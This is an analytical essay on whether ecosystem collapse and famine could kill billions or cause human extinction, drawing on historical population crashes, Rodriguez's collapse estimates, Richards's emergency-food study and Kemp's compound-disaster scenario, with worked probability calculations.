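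0.99<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.4, so *n* ≈ 91.

Over 91 years, people would have time to change what they grow and eat, and lower birth rates could shrink the population. A slow decline is therefore much less likely to kill billions than an equal loss within two years.

A slow decline has disadvantages too. The soot would clear and crops would grow again after about a decade, but ruined soil or an extinct pollinator might not come back. Demand for food would also rise at first. Mongabay cites a United Nations projection of 9.7 billion people in 2050, so even if harvests stayed at today's level, there would be about 14% less food per person by then. A slow decline could also make a sudden shock more dangerous, since countries with poor soil and empty grain stores would have less to fall back on when several harvests failed at the same time.

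### Emergency foods

People could also make food without sunlight or farmland. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* reports that Rivers and colleagues concluded that continued trade and rapid adaptation could prevent many, and potentially all, of the famine deaths in the nuclear model. But it also reports that Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues found severe disruption to trade even after smaller nuclear wars. The zero-trade assumption may be too pessimistic, but the cooperation needed to prevent those deaths seems at least as hard to believe after a nuclear war.

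In *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, Richards (2025) considers a more extreme disaster than any realistic ecosystem collapse. All crops die at once and never grow again, people cannot fish or use wild plants, and the United States has to feed itself without trade. The country's food stores are at their lowest in September, just before the main harvests. Richards calculates that even then they would last about 685 days if people ate 2,100 kilocalories each a day and stopped using grain for fuel and livestock. The 685 days allow for waste and spoilage, and include about six weeks of meat from slaughtered animals.

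The United States would then have to replace farming in less than two years. Growing crops under lamps would take almost seven times as much electricity as the country produces. Richards thinks a better option is to grow edible bacteria on natural gas, which companies already do to make animal feed. Feeding everyone this way would take about 16% of the country's annual gas production and 6% of its electricity. The factories would cost about $530 billion, or 1.9% of annual economic output. The gas could last for more than five centuries. With no warning, the factories would probably be ready before the food ran out, but there would be little room for error.

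Bacteria alone would not provide a complete diet. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* works out balanced diets from emergency foods for the largest nuclear case, but stresses how uncertain it is whether industry, energy supplies and trade would survive.

Richards's result is good evidence that the failure of farming would not cause human extinction, because it suggests that one country could feed more than 300 million people without crops. It is weaker evidence against mass death, because Richards chose the United States, which stores far more food per person than most countries and has unusually broad industry, and assumed that the disaster would leave its factories intact and its people unharmed. Many countries have little gas, few spare factories and only a few months of food, so the technology, like other substitutes for nature, would give the most help to people who were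 already best protected.

### How far harvests could fall

A simple calculation shows how much room there is between today's harvests and mass starvation. The world's crops contain roughly 5,900 kilocalories per person per day before any go to animals, fuel or waste. United Nations food statistics for 2010 give a similar figure. People had 2,855 kilocalories a day available, of which 82% came from plants, and about 43% of crop production went directly to food. That implies

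(2,855 × 0.82) / 0.43 ≈ 5,400 kilocalories.

The average person needs about 2,300. If harvests fell by a share *x* and people ate everything that remained, the share of humanity they could feed would be

5,900 × (1 − *x*) / 2,300.

With perfect sharing, harvests could fall by about 61% before anyone had to go hungry, and by about 80% before the world could feed only half its people. If a fifth of the crop were unavailable because farmers kept some for seed and some spoiled, these limits would be about 51% and 76%.

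In the nuclear famine model, countries share food well at home but not at all with each other. Judging by the model's two largest cases, half of humanity would be without food if crop production fell by roughly 60%.

Poverty could bring that point much closer. Suppose the richer half of the world now uses 8,000 kilocalories of crops per person, including what its livestock eat and what it burns or wastes, while the poorer half uses 3,800. The average is 5,900. If harvests fell and the richer half bought as much as before, the poorer half would have to absorb the entire loss:

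| Fall in harvests | Average left per person | Left for the richer half | Left for the poorer half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5,900 | 8,000 | 3,800 |
| 13% | 5,130 | 8,000 | 2,270 |
| 20% | 4,720 | 8,000 | 1,440 |
| 30% | 4,130 | 8,000 | 260 |

The poorer half would start to go short of food if production fell by about 13%. If it fell by 30%, they would have almost none, even though the world would still be growing nearly twice as much as everyone needed. If each person in the richer half also hoarded three months' food during the year, the poorer half would start to go short at a loss of only about 8%.

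The split between 8,000 and 3,800 is invented, and the outcome in a real market would be less severe. As grain prices rose, farmers would raise fewer animals and plant more land, and some governments would ration food or send aid. But unequal access to food does leave people hungry. Between 720 million and 811 million people were undernourished in 2020, even though farmers produced more than enough food for everyone. Exporting countries also tend to hoard food when harvests are poor.

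Unequal sharing makes mass death more likely but extinction less likely. If harvests fell by 80% and people shared the remaining food equally, everyone would get about 1,180 kilocalories a day, half of what they need, and would eventually starve if nothing changed. If half of them took all the food, the other half would die much sooner, but about 4 billion people would survive.

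## Populations that lost half or more, and whether survivors recover

A famine that killed half of humanity would leave about 4 billion people alive. No recorded disaster has killed that many, but several populations have lost a third, half or nine-tenths of their members, and what happened to them afterwards is the best evidence on whether survivors recover. Disease caused most of those deaths and left the farmland intact, so these cases are only a partial guide to how people would fare after their ecosystems failed.

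### The Black Death

Plague reached Sicily in October 1347 and spread across Europe and the Middle East over the next five years. Nobody counted the dead, so *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020) relies on death rates for 274 places that historians have estimated from parish registers, wills, tax rolls, tombstones and chronicles. The average, weighted by population, is 40%. About 80% of people died in Trento and 45% in nearby Verona, while relatively few died in Milan.

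Good records of the Black Death survive for only some parts of western Europe, and many of them describe towns, although at least three-quarters of Europeans lived in the countryside. *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe* (Izdebski, Guzowski and colleagues, 2022) uses pollen to fill the gaps. When half the farmers in a district die, fields go unsown and less cereal pollen settles in nearby lakes and bogs. The paper compares the century before the plague with the century after, using 1,634 samples from 261 sites. Farming shrank sharply in some regions, including southern Sweden and central Italy, but held steady or grew in others, such as Poland.

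If Izdebski and colleagues are right, the often-quoted figure of 50% is too high for Europe as a whole. Pollen is only indirect evidence of deaths, because newcomers could have taken over a dead family's fields within a few years. But if half the people had died everywhere, there would probably have been too few newcomers to do this across Europe.

Governments, courts and the Church survived the plague even in badly hit countries. Crops went unharvested, and real wages in England fell by about 20% in two years, yet by 1349 the English government was passing laws to stop labourers from demanding higher pay. England and France paused their war and resumed serious campaigning in 1355. Labourers in England and northern Italy eventually earned more, because there were fewer of them. Minorities fared much worse. At least 363 European towns had Jewish communities before the plague, and people who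 blamed Jews for the disease killed or expelled about half of those communities.

Regrowth was slow. *Pandemics and cities* finds that cities regained their earlier populations within two centuries on average, though Florence took much longer. Plague kept coming back, and Brewminate, a history website, suggests that Europe might have recovered from a single outbreak in a generation or two. A population can apparently make up a large loss fairly quickly if the cause goes away, but ruined soil or a warmer climate would persist.

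### The Americas after 1492

European ships brought smallpox, measles and other diseases to people in the Americas who had no immunity, and war, slavery and hunger added to the deaths. *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (Koch, Brierley and colleagues, 2019) estimates that 60.5 million people lived there in 1492 and that the Indigenous population fell by 90% over the next century, to about 6 million. According to The World's *European colonization of the Americas killed 10 percent of world population*, no other event has killed so large a share of humanity.

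These figures are much less certain than they look. Europeans reached Mexico in 1519, but the first comprehensive census there dates from 1568, after several epidemics. Historians have to estimate earlier populations from tribute payments, the sizes of armies, baptisms and the remains of houses. Their estimates for the island of Hispaniola range from 60,000 to 8 million people.

Koch and colleagues collected 119 regional estimates, added them up in every possible combination and took the median total. The method gives careful and careless estimates equal weight. Half of the totals lie between 44.8 million and 78.2 million, a range that reflects disagreement among scholars but not errors they may all share. Two older datasets start from about 41 million people and imply losses of 65% and 76% by 1600. The loss may therefore have been smaller than 90%, but all these estimates put it well above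 half.

The Aztec and Inca empires fell at least as much because of Spanish conquest as because of disease. Smaller institutions lasted longer. Spain governed partly through Indigenous nobles and town councils, one Maya kingdom stayed independent until 1697, and farmers in Yucatán still clear, plant and rest small plots under the old *milpa* system. Many of the original societies never recovered, and the hemisphere's population did not return to 60 million until around the middle of the nineteenth century, by which time many of its people were Europeans, Africans or their descendants.

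Nature recovered much faster. Forest and scrub grew back over roughly 56 million hectares of abandoned farmland, an area about the size of France, and took up about 7.4 billion tonnes of carbon. Survivors who kept access to land had far more of it per person than their grandparents had, and much of that land was becoming more fertile.

### Rapa Nui and Norse Greenland

The best-known story of a people destroying the ecosystem that supported them is about Rapa Nui, or Easter Island. Polynesian settlers arrived by about 1250, and over the following centuries felling, fire and seed-eating rats destroyed the island's palm forest. In the version the geographer Jared Diamond made famous, the population grew to perhaps 15,000 and then crashed through famine and war in the 1600s, leaving about 3,000 people when Dutch sailors landed in 1722.

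Nobody counted the islanders before then, so estimates of the supposed crash depend on how many people archaeologists think the island could once have fed. In 2024 geneticists looked for evidence of a crash in the genomes of 15 islanders who had lived between about 1670 and 1950. A severe crash should leave long identical stretches of DNA among the descendants of the few survivors. The team found no sign of a crash in the 1600s and concluded that the population had grown slowly from settlement until the 1860s. Fifteen genomes should be enough to detect a fall of four-fifths, though perhaps not a mild decline.

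Rapa Nui lost its forest, but the islanders grew sweet potatoes in gardens covered with broken rock, which kept the soil moist and sheltered the plants from wind. The island now looks like evidence that a small society can lose nearly all its trees and still feed itself.

Outsiders later caused a documented population crash on Easter Island. In 1862 and 1863 slave raiders from Peru carried off about 1,500 people, and the few who returned brought smallpox. By 1877 only about 110 islanders remained. They kept their language but lost the ability to read their script. The island had fewer than 3,000 residents until the 1990s, and its recovery depended on supplies, medicine and newcomers, mainly from Chile.

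The Norse colony in Greenland did not recover. Farmers from Iceland settled there in about 985, and archaeologists estimate from the remains of farms that the colony had perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 people at its peak. The smaller of its two settlements was empty by about 1400. The last written record from the larger one describes a wedding in 1408, and within a few decades that settlement was empty too.

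Nobody knows how many of the Norse starved and how many sailed away. The climate had grown colder, the rising sea had covered some pasture, and Europeans were paying less for walrus ivory, the colony's main export. The Norse tried to adapt, and their bones show that they ate more and more seal. Inuit hunters lived through the same cold in Greenland because they had better equipment and skills for hunting at sea. The colony's fate suggests that a few thousand isolated people at the limit of what their farming can support are in real danger. It also shows that an environment where one society fails can support another with different skills.

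### Three catastrophes of increasing size

Past population crashes all left large populations elsewhere. In her 2020 post *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, Luisa Rodriguez asked what would happen if the whole world lost 50%, 90% or 99.99% of its people and civilisation then collapsed. She defines collapse as industrial farming, water, power, transport, communications and government all failing almost everywhere for more than six months. She doesn't estimate how likely the initial deaths are.

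| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial deaths | 50% | 90% | 99.99% |
| Survivors | 4 billion | 800 million | 800,000 |
| Example | Pandemic | Nuclear war and nuclear winter | War with nuclear and biological weapons |
| Infrastructure | Intact | Badly damaged | Badly damaged |
| Climate | Unchanged | Severe cooling for up to ten years | Severe cooling for up to ten years |
| Extinction within about a generation | "Exceedingly unlikely" | "Very unlikely" | "Fairly unlikely" |

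According to a commenter on the post, the label for Case 2 means a probability of 1% to 10%. Rodriguez writes that the extra difficulties in Case 3 add 10% to 20%. If she means percentage points, her estimate for Case 3 is 11% to 30%. In one sentence she calls extinction "fairly likely" in that case, but this contradicts the rest of her argument and looks like a slip.

Stored supplies matter a great deal to her answer, because they would give survivors a "grace period" in which to learn to farm, fish and hunt. If the world's food stocks could feed everyone for *D* months, a fraction *f* of them survived the disaster and a share *s* of people were alive to eat them, they would last for

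*D* × *f* / *s* months.

With six months of stocks and no damage, the survivors in Case 1 would have food for a year. Rodriguez assumes that the wars in the other two cases destroy 55% of supplies. The remaining food would last about 27 months in Case 2 and over 2,000 years in Case 3, though it would spoil long before the Case 3 survivors could eat it all. A commenter points out that stocks are closer to three months just before the northern harvest, which would halve all these figures.

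Many survivors would need only a short grace period before supporting themselves. Between 1 and 2 billion people live by subsistence farming, and Rodriguez thinks at least a tenth of those still alive could survive without outside supplies. She takes seriously that European explorers have starved in places where local people lived well. The Franklin expedition, for example, lost more than 100 men in the Arctic, where Inuit had hunted for centuries. But modern survivors would have survival manuals, knives, matches and plastic sheeting, and many would still be in places they knew.

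#### Conflict over supplies

Rodriguez doubts that civilisation would collapse everywhere in Case 1. If it did, she expects violent competition for food to reduce the 4 billion survivors to between 10 million and 100 million. Sociologists have found that people mostly cooperate after disasters, but the people they studied could expect help to arrive. She thinks the fighting would die down once the remaining supplies could support everyone still alive.

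One commenter strongly disagrees that Case 1 would lead to such losses, arguing that half as many people need half as much food and could grow it on the better half of the land with the better half of the machinery. Another replies that in a pandemic deadly enough to kill half of humanity, people might stay away from work, causing power and transport to fail. Both points seem right, but the Black Death supports the first, since Europe resumed producing food without a second round of deaths anywhere near the scale Rodriguez describes.

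In Case 2, Rodriguez thinks that fighting among survivors could cause extinction only if they used weapons of mass destruction, and that people who could barely feed themselves would struggle to use such weapons against hundreds of scattered groups. A commenter is less reassured, because survivors might regain the use of those weapons before they rebuilt governments able to restrain that use, and because people also fight for revenge.

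#### How many groups, and how independent

If the survivors live in *n* separate groups, and each has a probability *q* of dying out independently of the others, the probability that all of them die out is

*q*<sup>*n*</sup>.

Rodriguez uses this formula to show how pessimistic someone must be to expect extinction. With 800,000 survivors in 800 groups of 1,000, even a 99% chance of failure for each group gives

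0.99<sup>800</sup> ≈ 0.0003,

or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 10,000 the answer rises to 45%, but she thinks a group that size would have at most a 90% chance of failing, which brings the answer down to about 1 in 5,000. With only eight groups of 100,000, each with an 80% chance of failing, it would be 17%.

A commenter noted that Rodriguez calls it implausible that 99% of large groups would fail, yet expects conflict in Case 1 to kill between 97.5% and 99.75% of the people who survived the initial disaster. Even so, at least 10 million people would survive that conflict.

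Independence is a more serious difficulty. Rodriguez acknowledges that a nuclear winter would affect every group to some extent, and that her formula understates the danger when groups share a threat. To see by how much, let *c* be the probability of something that kills every group at once. The chance of extinction becomes

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*<sup>*n*</sup>.

With 800 groups the second term almost vanishes, even if each group is very likely to fail, so the chance of extinction is roughly *c*. If a shared cause has a 5% chance of occurring, the chance of extinction is about 5% whether there are 800 groups or 8,000. The formula is therefore good evidence that droughts, local epidemics and bad leadership would not cause human extinction, but it does not estimate the danger from changes to an ocean or atmosphere that every group depends on.

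She guesses that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, because so few people could easily fail to grow food or be unlucky with natural shocks. She bases this on judgement rather than a model, and reports spending about an hour on some of the questions behind it.

### Routes to extinction that take longer

Several commenters accepted most of this but said it did not address their main worry. Rodriguez considers only whether people would die out fairly directly, within about a generation and without a second catastrophe. A collapse could also lead to extinction by leaving survivors exposed to a later disaster, or unable to rebuild for so long that something eventually killed them. She says she set these possibilities aside.

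The objection most relevant to ecosystem collapse came from a commenter who asked about a "hothouse" world, with more than 6°C of warming and changes in ocean chemistry. That would develop over 30 to 200 years or more. By the time civilisation failed, people might already have eaten the food stocks, slaughtered the livestock and fished out the seas, so survivors would have no grace period. Rodriguez accepts in her footnotes that her second case does not apply to every kind of climate change, and she suggests further work on more frequent natural disasters.

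The low probabilities in her post are therefore fair evidence about a sudden disaster followed by gradual improvement, but they do not estimate humanity's chance of surviving a long decline.

### The smallest group that could survive

Rodriguez puts the minimum viable population for humans at 100 to 1,000 people. When a commenter asked for the source, another commenter pointed to a paper by the economist Robin Hanson and the studies it cites. Wiblin and Harris (2021), in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, say one group of about 300 would be enough. Conservation biologists often give figures in the thousands for other species.

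Much of the gap comes from what each figure is meant to guard against. A small population loses genetic variation because some gene variants fail to be passed on by chance. With *N* breeding individuals, the share of variation left after *t* generations is about

(1 − 1/(2*N*))<sup>*t*</sup>.

A population with 50 breeders keeps 90% of its genetic variation after ten generations but only 67% after forty. With 500 breeders, the figures are 99% and 96%. A rule of thumb from 1980 is therefore that a species needs 50 breeding individuals to avoid serious inbreeding in the short term and 500 to stay adaptable in the long term.

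Those numbers count breeders in an idealised population. A real population includes children, old people and adults who never have children, and some families are much larger than others, so 500 breeders may require several thousand people. Estimates that also allow for storms, epidemics and runs of bad luck are higher. The median was about 4,200 individuals in a 2007 survey of estimates for 212 species. A higher standard of safety also requires more people, so a 99% chance of lasting forty generations takes a larger population than a 90% chance of lasting a century.

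People have an advantage over most of those species because they can store food, care for the sick and avoid marrying close relatives. Rodriguez also notes that a group below the minimum isn't doomed. She cites an estimate that today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago, and they grew in number despite higher rates of several inherited diseases. This is good evidence that inbreeding alone need not destroy a small group, but much weaker evidence that 350 people could survive alone, because the founders lived among millions of other Europeans who grew food and traded with them. The 110 people left on Rapa Nui in 1877 also had outside help.

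The total number of survivors matters less than whether enough of them can meet. If the 800,000 people in Case 3 lived in bands of ten spread evenly over the world's land, each of the 80,000 bands would have about 1,900 square kilometres, or a square 43 kilometres across. Neighbours on the same continent could reach one another on foot within days if they knew where to go. Rodriguez thinks water sources, roads and abandoned cities would draw people together. She worries most that fear of infection could keep them apart, though she doubts that thousands of groups would all avoid each other for a generation.

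### Islands and other refuges

A refuge is a place where people could survive a disaster that kills most others. In her interview with Wiblin and Harris, Rodriguez names New Zealand, Tasmania, the Pacific islands and the coast of Chile. Distance could protect islands from an epidemic or a war, and the sea would provide fish and seaweed when crops failed. Refuges also make groups of survivors more independent of each other, so a single local disaster is less likely to reach them all.

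No refuge suits every disaster. An island that could close its harbours to a plague might still depend on imported fuel and fertiliser, as the Norse in Greenland depended on European buyers and iron. New Zealand's mild climate would help in a nuclear winter, but a much hotter world might favour land nearer the poles. Coastal people would be vulnerable if warming and acidification ruined the fisheries. A good refuge from ecosystem collapse needs soil, fresh water, crops and seed that will remain usable without outside help, and people who already know how to use them.

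Rodriguez expects survivors to be widely scattered, but she accepts that a single shock could plausibly kill everyone if they were all confined to one place, such as one part of Australia. An ecosystem collapse that left only a few habitable places would put people in that position, even if each place could support millions.

### Survivors without a working biosphere

The Black Death left Europe's fields, animals and buildings in place. Survivors' prospects depend more on whether these remain than on how many people died. Suppose 8 billion people live on land that can feed 8 billion. If a plague kills half of them, the survivors have land that could feed twice their number. If failing soils halve what the land can feed, 4 billion people may also survive, but they have nothing to spare, and the next bad harvest kills more of them.

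Survivors of an ecosystem collapse would therefore miss the advantage that helped past populations to recover. They might also damage what was left. One commenter on Rodriguez's post warns that hungry people could hunt the best food animals to extinction, so that the land would support far fewer hunters than it did in prehistory. Rodriguez cites an estimate that the Earth could support about 10 million hunter-gatherers. If that number fell by 94%, as the mass of wild vertebrates has since 11,000 years ago, about

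10 million × 0.06 = 600,000

people could live that way. This is a very rough figure. It ignores wild plants, and many animals would multiply once most hunters had gone. But it suggests that even a badly depleted world could support far more than a minimum viable population, provided that the depletion stopped there.

It is harder to say whether the decline would stop. In Rodriguez's second and third cases, ordinary farming becomes possible again within ten years. But a centimetre of topsoil can take a century or more to form, and the northern cod took more than 30 years to recover even partly. Survivors could not live on stored food until damage like this was repaired, so they would have to live permanently on what remained.

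Outside help would also be harder to find. Rapa Nui had help from Chile, and a ruined district in fourteenth-century Europe could attract settlers from a less damaged one. After a worldwide collapse, help could come only from the regions that had suffered least, and they might have little to give.

All of this makes a poor, precarious recovery more likely than history alone would suggest, but it raises the likelihood of extinction much less. Extinction would require living conditions to keep getting worse in every refuge until each could support fewer than a few hundred or a few thousand people. A poor environment would not be enough, since Rapa Nui's farmers and Greenland's Inuit both lived for centuries in places with few resources. The most plausible causes of extinction would be lasting, global changes, such as extreme heat or the failure of life in the oceans.

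### Rebuilding industry

People could survive for thousands of years without regaining electricity, antibiotics or a population in the billions. Any recovery would have to start with population growth. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Rodriguez calculates that a population could recover from a 90% loss in about 100 years at 2.2% a year, the fastest the world's population has ever grown, or in about 240 years at a slower rate she associates with farming societies.

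European history suggests that even 240 years is optimistic. A city that lost 40% of its people and took two centuries to regain them grew by about 0.26% a year. At that rate a tenfold increase takes

ln(10) / 0.0026 ≈ 890 years.

Plague kept returning during those two centuries, so survivors might do better in a healthier world, or worse in a damaged one where they were short of food and had no modern medicine.

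In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?*, Rodriguez also studies how long it would take to rebuild industry. She wrote the draft in 2019 and 2020 and published it in 2022, warning that parts of it are probably wrong. Farming began independently in several regions soon after the last ice age, so she expects people to reinvent it readily in a suitable climate. Industrialisation is harder to judge because it has happened only once. Some historians think ancient Rome and Song-dynasty China came close to industrialising, while others think Britain had a rare combination of coal, high wages and a culture of invention.

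She treats the wait for an industrial revolution as random, with an average of 10,000 years after farming begins. The chance that it has happened by year *t* is then

1 − *e*<sup>−*t*/10,000</sup>,

which puts the wait between about 500 and 30,000 years in nine cases out of ten. Her pessimistic version has an average of 90,000 years. She then supposes that leftover tools, buildings and books would make the process 3 to 90 times faster. This gives 100 to 3,700 years on her main assumptions and 1,000 to 33,000 on the pessimistic ones.

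That estimate relies heavily on books. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, of which some 80,000 are in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Dry air can preserve paper for centuries. But people can lose a skill even when they have an example to copy. People in the Torres Islands of Vanuatu lost the ability to build seagoing canoes, and Europeans went without Roman-style concrete until the nineteenth century even though the Pantheon was still standing. Rodriguez argues that written instructions would make such losses less likely. They would help less with skills that people learn mainly by practice, such as surgery.

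To estimate the odds of recovery, she assumes that survivors would face only the natural extinction risk that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues inferred from the survival of the genus *Homo*, at most 1 in 870,000 a year. That gives a 97% to 99.99% chance of rebuilding before dying out. The result depends heavily on the borrowed figure. If a damaged biosphere made the annual risk ten times as high, the chance of lasting 33,000 years would be

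*e*<sup>−33,000 / 87,000</sup> ≈ 68%.

Nobody has measured what the multiplier should be. The calculation also assumes that people who survive long enough will rebuild, which would be false if something made industry impossible.

#### Whether enough fuel is left

Depleted fossil fuels are the most commonly suggested obstacle to recovery. Britain industrialised with coal that miners could reach using simple tools, but people have since burned much of the coal, oil and gas that was easiest to get. What remains is often deep underground or needs advanced equipment to extract, and survivors could not build that equipment without energy.

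Rodriguez replies that plenty of accessible coal is left. The North Antelope Rochelle surface mine in Wyoming produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice as much as all of Great Britain produced in 1850. This is a strong answer for one recovery, at least for people who live near such a mine or can ship coal from it, though early output would be far lower without the enormous machines that modern surface mines use. Rodriguez is less confident that there would be enough fuel for several recoveries in a row.

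Her other answer is charcoal, which burns hotter than coal and can be made wherever trees grow, but needs a great deal of land. A hectare of managed woodland yields very roughly as much heat each year as 2.5 tonnes of coal, so replacing the 50 million tons of coal Britain used in 1850 would have taken about 20 million hectares, nearly nine-tenths of the island. A depopulated world might have that much woodland to spare. The 56 million hectares that grew back in the Americas after 1492 could have supplied nearly three times as much heat each year as Britain got from coal in 1850. Waterwheels and windmills would reduce the need for charcoal.

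But the same soils and rainfall would have to support both trees and crops. If ecosystems had failed, charcoal would be scarce where farming was hardest, and coal could not replace the harvests that let people work in mines and workshops instead of on farms. Rodriguez now thinks lasting stagnation is somewhat more likely than she did when she wrote the draft, mainly because of climate change. Extreme warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures would not return to today's level for hundreds of thousands of years.

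## Combined disasters and other routes by which everyone could die

A series of disasters might kill everyone even if none of them could do so alone. Kemp describes such a series in a scenario, set in 2075, that he calls speculative. A scenario can show that each step on a path to extinction could plausibly lead to the next, but not how likely the path is. It can also reveal connections that specialists in a single danger tend to miss. Detail can mislead readers, because it often makes a story easier to believe even though each added detail makes the story less likely to come true.

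### Kemp's scenario

In this scenario, the world has warmed by 4°C by 2075. That is well above what countries' present plans imply, so it would take both high emissions and a climate more sensitive than scientists expected. Kemp reports findings that imply an 18% chance that doubling the concentration of greenhouse gases would cause at least 4.5°C of warming.

A huge hurricane then hits New York, and NATO responds with solar geoengineering, spraying particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the Earth. The particles fall out within a year or two, so someone has to keep replacing them. If the spraying stops, warming that would have taken decades arrives within years. Beard and Kemp (2024), in *Existential Change*, consider this "termination shock" the method's greatest danger. Spraying would probably improve the average outcome but make the worst one worse.

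In the scenario, spraying particles to cool the Earth worsens international tensions, and a nuclear war breaks out. The nuclear winter disables the spraying system. A few billion people survive, which is consistent with models of famine after nuclear war, but they then face 4.5°C of warming within decades. Kemp does not say how much warming the particles had been offsetting. Unless it was nearly 4.5°C, part of the later warming would have to be the Earth's recovery from the nuclear winter.

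Ecosystem collapse matters most at this point. Survivors who cannot farm might turn to fishing, but ocean acidification, fertiliser run-off and the loss of species have already depleted the fisheries. Wild animals move as temperatures change and bring new diseases to people. An altered smallpox virus is also spreading, having escaped when staff hurriedly evacuated a high-security laboratory just before the war. The survivors cannot restart the spraying, since many have rejected industry and the rest have no cheap fossil fuel. The last human, a malnourished woman with smallpox scars, dies near Dunedin in New Zealand.

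The early steps are easier to believe than the last one. If 3 billion people survive the war, the population has halved about 1.5 times. Falling to 1,000 people would take another 21.5 halvings, and Kemp covers nearly all of them in a few sentences. Smallpox spreads from person to person, so it tends to die out among small, scattered groups. Failing to rebuild industry would not kill everyone either, because people lived without it for most of their history. The scenario is a good account of how billions could die, but it does not explain why every isolated group would die too.

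### How the probabilities combine

The whole scenario happens only if every link does, so its probability is the chance of the first link, multiplied by the chance of the second if the first has happened, and so on. The percentages below are invented and only show how the multiplication works.

| Link | Chance, if all earlier links have happened |
|---|---|
| The world warms by 4°C by 2075 | 5% |
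| Governments start large-scale spraying | 50% |
| A nuclear war causes a severe winter and stops the spraying | 10% |
| Survivors fail to restart it before the heat returns | 80% |
| Fisheries and other wild foods have largely failed | 50% |
| New diseases and an escaped pathogen reach most survivors | 30% |
| Everyone dies | 5% |

The product is 0.0015%, or about 1 in 67,000, even though three of the seven links are at least as likely as not.

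However, that is the probability of only one scenario. Others could end the same way, so the total risk could be much higher. For instance, Kemp notes that a pandemic or a solar flare could also stop the spraying. If there were 100 such scenarios, all equally likely and none overlapping, the total risk would be 0.15%, or about 1 in 670.

It is also easy to make the product too small by using each disaster's ordinary probability instead of its probability once the others have happened. Suppose that three disasters each have a 10% chance of occurring. If they are unrelated, the chance of all three is

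0.1<sup>3</sup> = 0.1%.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that relations between the great powers turn hostile. Each disaster has a 40% chance in a hostile world and a 2.5% chance in a cooperative one. Each still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of all three is

0.2 × 0.4<sup>3</sup> + 0.8 × 0.025<sup>3</sup> ≈ 1.3%,

which is about 13 times as high. The nuclear war in Kemp's scenario is a shared cause of this sort, because it kills billions of people and also ends the spraying.

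### Whether one hazard could be enough

Kemp concludes that "no single hazard is an existential risk". He thinks the outcome also depends on how many people a hazard reaches, how vulnerable they are and how they respond. An equal, cooperative society with good technology, he thinks, might have survived the ecological conditions that the people in his scenario faced. He cites the Maya city-state of Caracol, which coped well with one drought. A similar drought later coincided with a rapid and lasting crisis, apparently because the city was by then suffering from war and inequality.

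Beard and Kemp would therefore rather ask how much climate change adds to the total risk in a given scenario. They think it is a mistake to ask whether climate change is an existential risk. They point out that 3°C of warming might be manageable in a cooperative world but catastrophic in a divided one.

The same approach shows how much ecosystem collapse could matter as a risk factor. Suppose that war and disease together have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction if the survivors have healthy soils and fisheries, and a 5 in 10,000 chance if they do not. Ecosystem collapse would then account for four-fifths of the risk in the second case. Nobody has measured the real figures. Without at least a rough estimate, calling something a risk factor is not very informative, since almost anything that weakens a society could qualify.

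Some hazards need far fewer extra failures than others to cause extinction, so Kemp's thesis is too strong if it means that all hazards are alike in this respect. For example, a hazard with a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring and a 50% chance of killing everyone if it does would pose a 1 in 200,000 risk of extinction. A hazard with a 1 in 10 chance of occurring, which causes extinction only if four more things go wrong, each with a 10% chance, would pose a 1 in 100,000 risk. These risks are similar, but people could stop the second hazard at any of several points, whereas their best defence against the first would be to prevent it.

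Kemp also makes the weaker, more defensible claim that no single hazard is *likely* to cause extinction directly. This fits what is known about ordinary ecosystem collapse. Overfishing, soil loss and pollinator decline could each kill everyone only after many further failures.

### Mapping hunger and collapse

Richards, Lupton and Allwood (2024), in *Re-Framing the Threat of Global Warming*, tried to map one of these chains from published evidence. They reviewed about 3,000 publications and kept 41 studies of how climate change and food shortages have affected people since 1990. Nine dealt with starvation, 20 with conflict and 12 with emigration. The team drew a diagram of the causes and effects in each study, then merged the diagrams into one with 39 variables and 105 links.

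The map begins with population growth and consumption, which raise emissions. Climate change then brings droughts, crop diseases and other hazards that reduce harvests. Whether people go hungry also depends on trade, prices and public services. Hunger can lead to starvation, conflict and emigration, and some of these effects feed back into the causes. War, for example, disrupts farming and causes more hunger. Migrants can strain food supplies and services in the countries they reach, which may lead to conflict there. The map contains about 32,000 feedback loops.

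A large number of loops does not mean that collapse is likely, because a few links can combine into thousands of loops. The map shows which variables affect one another, but not how large the effects are, how long they take or how likely they are. Researchers know roughly how little food a person can survive on, but Richards and colleagues found no comparable threshold at which hunger leads to war or mass emigration. Where studies disagreed about how one variable affected another, the team used the relationship that most studies supported.

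None of the 41 studies covered societal collapse itself, because no modern society has collapsed in the way ancient ones did. The team used starvation, deaths in conflict and emigration as substitutes. These are reasonable measures of one country's collapse, but emigration is a poor measure of danger to the species, since people who leave are still alive. The team also left out studies of institutional breakdown, which would matter a great deal in Kemp's scenario.

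Kemp calls this perhaps the best study so far of how such risks spread, but notes that it covers only climate change, not the wider set of ecological crises. The study provides evidence for several of the links between failed harvests and mass death, but it includes no link from societal collapse to extinction.

### A runaway greenhouse

A runaway greenhouse effect could kill everyone without a chain of human failures. Warmer air can hold more water vapour, which traps heat and warms the air further. Normally a warmer planet also radiates more heat into space, which limits the warming. But if the air became hot and wet enough, the escaping heat would stop increasing, and the planet would keep warming until its oceans evaporated. Something like this may have happened on Venus.

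Kemp considers a runaway greenhouse like the one on Venus the only semi-plausible way that people could directly end all life on Earth. It would be an exception to his thesis, because no society could survive it, however equal or cooperative. But in 2009 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reported that human activity had virtually no chance of causing one. Kemp says it is unclear whether that judgement still holds, because changes in clouds cause extreme warming in some later models. He warns that these models are simple and rely on many assumptions.

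The geological record supports the IPCC. The sea surface warmed by about 10°C at the end of the Permian, and the oceans did not boil away. The comparison is not exact because the Sun is about 2% brighter now, but a runaway greenhouse would be a serious possibility only if the models were very wrong.

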